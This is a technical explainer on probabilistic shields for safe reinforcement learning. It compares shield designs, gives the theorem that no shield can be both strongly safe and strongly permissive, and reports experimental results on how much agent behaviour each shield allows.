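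In tests on the arcade game Pac-Man, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84% in the smallest maze, with one ghost. With three or four ghosts, the agent won at most 7% of games, because the shield looked only ten steps ahead and could not keep the ghosts from encircling the player.

If some action in a state has no risk, optval is 0 and the shield allows only riskless actions, for any positive δ. In the mine, leaving the pump off has no risk, so a δ-shield also keeps the pump off forever. An additive variant avoids this by allowing actions whose risk exceeds the least risk by at most a fixed amount.

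### How acceptable steps add up

Neither variant limits the total risk. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show this with a two-step example in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, adapted here to a drone flight. The drone passes two buildings. At each, it can take a shortcut with a 10% chance of crashing or a detour with no risk. The landing then has an unavoidable 10% chance of crashing. The limit on the total risk is 20%.

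| Route | Risk of a crash |
|---|---|
| Two detours | 10% |
| One shortcut, one detour | 19% |
| Two shortcuts | 27.1% |

At each building, the least risk for the rest of the flight is 10%, and the shortcut raises it to 19%. A δ-shield with δ = 1/2 therefore allows both shortcuts, and a drone that takes both exceeds the limit. With ten buildings, every shortcut would still pass, but the total risk would be 69%. (The paper introduces its example with a limit of 10%, but by its own later figures a single risky action already exceeds that.)

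Jansen and colleagues warned that a series of bad choices could still cause harm with high probability. They considered assuming the worst possible choices after each action and comparing the result with a fixed limit, but noted that this could cause deadlocks or restrict the agent too much.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

The drone's shield could avoid the problem by keeping track of earlier shortcuts. But Heck and colleagues prove that even a shield with a complete record of the run cannot have both of these properties:

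- **Strong safety:** whatever policy the agent follows, the shielded policy stays within the limit.
- **Strong permissiveness:** the shield never changes a policy that is already within the limit.

The proof uses a process that goes left or right with probability 1/2 each. On either branch, the agent can choose a harmless action or one that is certain to cause harm. The risk limit is 0.5, so a policy may take the harmful action on one branch, which gives a risk of exactly 0.5, but not on both, which makes harm certain.

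Suppose a shield has both properties, and consider an agent that would take the harmful action on both branches. If the process goes left, there are two cases:

1. The shield changes the agent's choice. It must then also change the choice of an agent that is harmful on the left and harmless on the right, because the run so far is identical. That agent is within the limit, so the shield is not strongly permissive.
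2. The shield leaves the choice alone. To prevent certain harm, it must then intervene when the process goes right. But it would also intervene there against an agent that is harmless on the left and harmful on the right, which is within the limit too.

Either way, the shield lacks one of the properties. The right decision depends on what the agent would have done on the branch it did not reach, which the run does not show. Adding a random step before the branching extends the proof to every limit strictly between 0 and 1. At a limit of 0, the properties do not conflict, because a policy that is harmful on even one branch is unsafe, so classical shields have both.

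### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield must therefore make some assumption about the paths the agent did not take. The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible there. It allows the agent's next choice if

Σₖ Pr(hₖ) · [Q(sₖ, dₖ) − V(sₖ)] ≤ ν − V(s₀)

Here ν is the limit, V(s) is the least achievable risk from state s, and Q(s, d) is the risk if the agent chooses d and then acts as safely as possible. Pr(hₖ) is the probability of the run up to step k. The sum is the extra risk the agent has taken so far, including the present choice, and the right side is the most extra risk the limit allows.

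In the drone example, the limit is 10 percentage points of extra risk. The first shortcut adds 9. The drone has a 90% chance of reaching the second, which would add another 8.1 and exceed the limit, so the shield blocks it.

The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour elsewhere and adds up the risk the agent has avoided. For the drone, the worst total risk is 27.1%, so it must avoid at least 7.1 percentage points before it may take a risk. The first detour avoids 8.1 points, so the shield requires a detour at the first building and allows a shortcut at the second.

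Both shields keep the drone within its limit, but in the branching example, the optimistic shield allows the harmful action on either branch, so harm is certain if the agent chooses it on both. The pessimistic shield blocks it on both, although allowing it on one would be acceptable.

Heck and colleagues prove that the optimistic shield is strongly permissive but only weakly safe. Weak safety means that the choices along any single run could belong to some safe policy. The pessimistic shield is strongly safe but only weakly permissive. It intervenes only if the choices so far could belong to an unsafe policy.

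### Saturated shields and how to approach them

A saturated shield is strongly safe and cannot allow any further policy without losing that property. In the branching example, one saturated shield allows the harmful action only on the left and another only on the right. Others divide the risk, for instance by allowing the action with probability up to 0.3 on the left and up to 0.7 on the right. Every MDP has at least one saturated shield, but Heck and colleagues have no general algorithm for computing one.

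They instead build shields that approach saturation. The offline construction uses a log of situations and the choices an agent made in them:

1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take the next entry in the log and tentatively allow that choice, along with the choices that led to it.
3. Compute the highest risk of any policy the enlarged shield would allow.
4. Keep the addition if this risk is within the limit, and discard it otherwise.

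Every shield produced in the process is strongly safe. The order of the log matters because an early entry can use up risk that a more useful later entry needs. In the branching example, the harmful action that comes first in the log uses up the whole risk allowance.

The online construction needs no log. It starts from the same cautious shield, records the agent's proposals during an episode, and tries to add them once the episode ends. A risky choice is therefore blocked the first time and may be allowed later. Updating the shield at every step would avoid this delay but make the procedure unsafe. Whether the process went left or right, the shield would immediately add the harmful action on that side. The agent would then always cause harm, even though each updated shield is safe by itself.

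### How much the shields allow

Heck and colleagues compared the shields in four environments, which were a slippery corridor with a pit, a battery-powered device and two drone delivery maps. A greedy agent ignored safety, a timid one preferred safe actions, and a third acted at random. They tested three limits for each combination of environment and agent, giving 36 settings. The table shows five of them, all with a limit of 20%. "Allowed" is the share of the agent's choices that the shield left unchanged.

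| Setting | Risk without shield | Classical: allowed | Additive δ: risk / allowed | Offline: risk / allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 12.5% | 2% | 12.5% / 74% | 12.5% / 97% |
| Battery, greedy | 47.9% | 77% | 47.9% / 100% | 9.7% / 91% |
| Small drone map, greedy | 24.0% | 21% | 24.0% / 100% | 20.0% / 66% |
| Large drone map, greedy | 91.2% | 16% | 13.9% / 92% | 20.0% / 74% |
| Small drone map, random | 96.2% | 72% | 5.2% / 84% | 0% / 72% |

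In the corridor, the greedy agent was already within the limit, yet the classical shield changed 98% of its choices. The pessimistic shield behaved almost exactly like the classical one throughout. The original δ-shield did too, because every benchmark had a riskless policy.

The additive δ-shield exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 settings. Where it stayed within the limit, it sometimes allowed more than the offline shield, as on the large drone map. The offline shield gained nothing with the random agent on the small map, probably because a random agent seldom repeats a run, so few situations in the log come up again.

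The online shield usually allowed nearly as much as the offline one, though on the small map it allowed only 54% of the greedy agent's choices, against 66%. Its measured risks are less informative than those in the table because they come from simulated episodes of 50 steps, which can greatly understate risk. The optimistic shield, simulated in the same way, allowed essentially everything the random agent did on the small map, but its measured risk was 27% instead of 96%. The evidence for the online shield's safety is therefore the proof, not these measurements.

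In most settings, offline shields came close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000 steps of data. The slowest online shield handled about 700 decisions per second. Shields that use only the current state need less data, but they were often much more restrictive. On the small map, one such shield allowed 24% of the greedy agent's choices.

### Giving the agent a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit total risk by having the agent carry a budget, which starts at the limit. With each action, the agent also declares a budget for every state that might come next. The shield checks two conditions:

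- The average of the next budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the states, is no higher than the current budget.
- Each next budget is at least β, an upper bound on the least achievable risk from that state.

A bad state always needs a budget of 1. If the drone takes the first shortcut with a budget of 0.2, the 10% chance of a crash uses 0.1. The remaining 0.1 leaves the drone with a budget of at most 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11 if it survives. The second shortcut needs 0.19, so the shield blocks it.

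The budget also avoids the impossibility theorem, because the agent gives the shield information that the theorem's shields do not have. In the branching example, the agent must divide its budget of 0.5 before it learns which branch comes next. It can declare 1 for the left branch and 0 for the right, or the reverse, but not 1 for both. Every safe policy is allowed under some division, and the shield enforces the division the agent declares.

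In their 2026 paper on robust shielding, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extend this to uncertain transition probabilities. The weighted average must stay within the budget for every set of probabilities the model allows, and β must bound the worst-case risk. The shield exists if β at the initial state is no higher than the limit.

Such a shield is non-blocking because of a requirement on β. In every state that is not bad, some action must keep the worst-case average of β over the next states no higher than β in the current state. An agent whose budget is at least β can always take that action and declare the value of β in each possible next state as its budget there. This passes both conditions and leaves the agent with a sufficient budget wherever it arrives, so the same argument applies at the next step.

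If the probabilities come from data, there may be too little data for a shield to exist. Suppose the drone's operators estimate the landing risk with a 95% confidence interval. After one crash in 10 landings, the upper end is about 45%, above the 20% limit, so they cannot build a shield. After 10 crashes in 100, the upper end is about 18%, and a shield exists but forbids both shortcuts. If the shortcuts have the same crash rate as the landing, the operators need roughly 12,000 trials of each before the shield can allow one shortcut, because the true total risk of one shortcut and the landing is 19%, close to the limit.

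The experiments followed the same pattern. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples produced no robust shield. With more data, robust shields existed, and rewards rose towards those of an agent whose shield used the true probabilities. The robust shields met their safety requirement in every test, but each evaluation used only 15 episodes, too few to confirm a low risk.

Another approach is to choose the shield that scores best on some measure of permissiveness. *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (2025) maximizes the number of state-action pairs that remain available under uncertain probabilities. This count can rank shields that saturation cannot, but it gives a useless action the same weight as one the task requires.

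### Shields that learn their model during training

The method in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* periodically recomputes its shield from the probability ranges it learns during training. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action based on the highest risk in the range, while an optimistic shield allows it based on the lowest.

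This shield applies its limit to each decision separately, without counting risk the agent has already taken. If no action meets the limit, the shield allows those whose risk is close to the lowest available. The agent therefore always has an action to take, but the shield does not guarantee that the limit is met. In a simulated aircraft task with a limit of 5%, the final policy was unsafe in about 8% of episodes. At 5% of training steps, the agent picks a random action, even if the shield would block it. Otherwise, the agent might never collect the data needed to show that a blocked action is safe.

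The result can depend heavily on how far ahead the shield looks. In one task, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. Shields that looked at most 75 steps ahead let the agent take the dangerous road, and 40.1% of episodes ended in harm. A lookahead of 100 steps reduced that rate to zero. Most of the danger must have come late on the road, since a steady risk adding up to 40% would have exceeded the 5% limit within about ten steps. In another task, increasing the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps reduced unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the average reward fell from 24.6 to 1.2.

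### Choosing the acceptable risk

An algorithm can compute the least achievable risk, which is the lowest limit any shield can enforce, and estimate how much reward the agent gains as the limit rises. It cannot determine how much harm is acceptable in exchange for the extra reward. Users of the tool by Pranger and Könighofer set the risk limit themselves, and the tool's sample code sets it at 5% within 15 steps.

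Designers also need to specify what the risk limit covers. That tool limits the risk of each action, so the total risk can be much higher, whereas a budget shield limits the total over the whole run. Suppose each pumping step in the mine had a one-in-a-million chance of causing an explosion. A limit of 1% over the mine's life would allow about 10,000 pumping steps, after which the pump would have to stay off forever. A limit of 1% per day would let the pump keep running, but if the agent used the full allowance every day, the chance of an explosion within 100 days would be 63%.

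Designers also have to decide where the risk falls. If the two branches in the impossibility proof were flight paths over a school and over an empty warehouse, a shield that allowed the dangerous manoeuvre only over the school would be just as saturated as one that allowed it only over the warehouse. The order of the log would determine which of these shields the offline construction produced.
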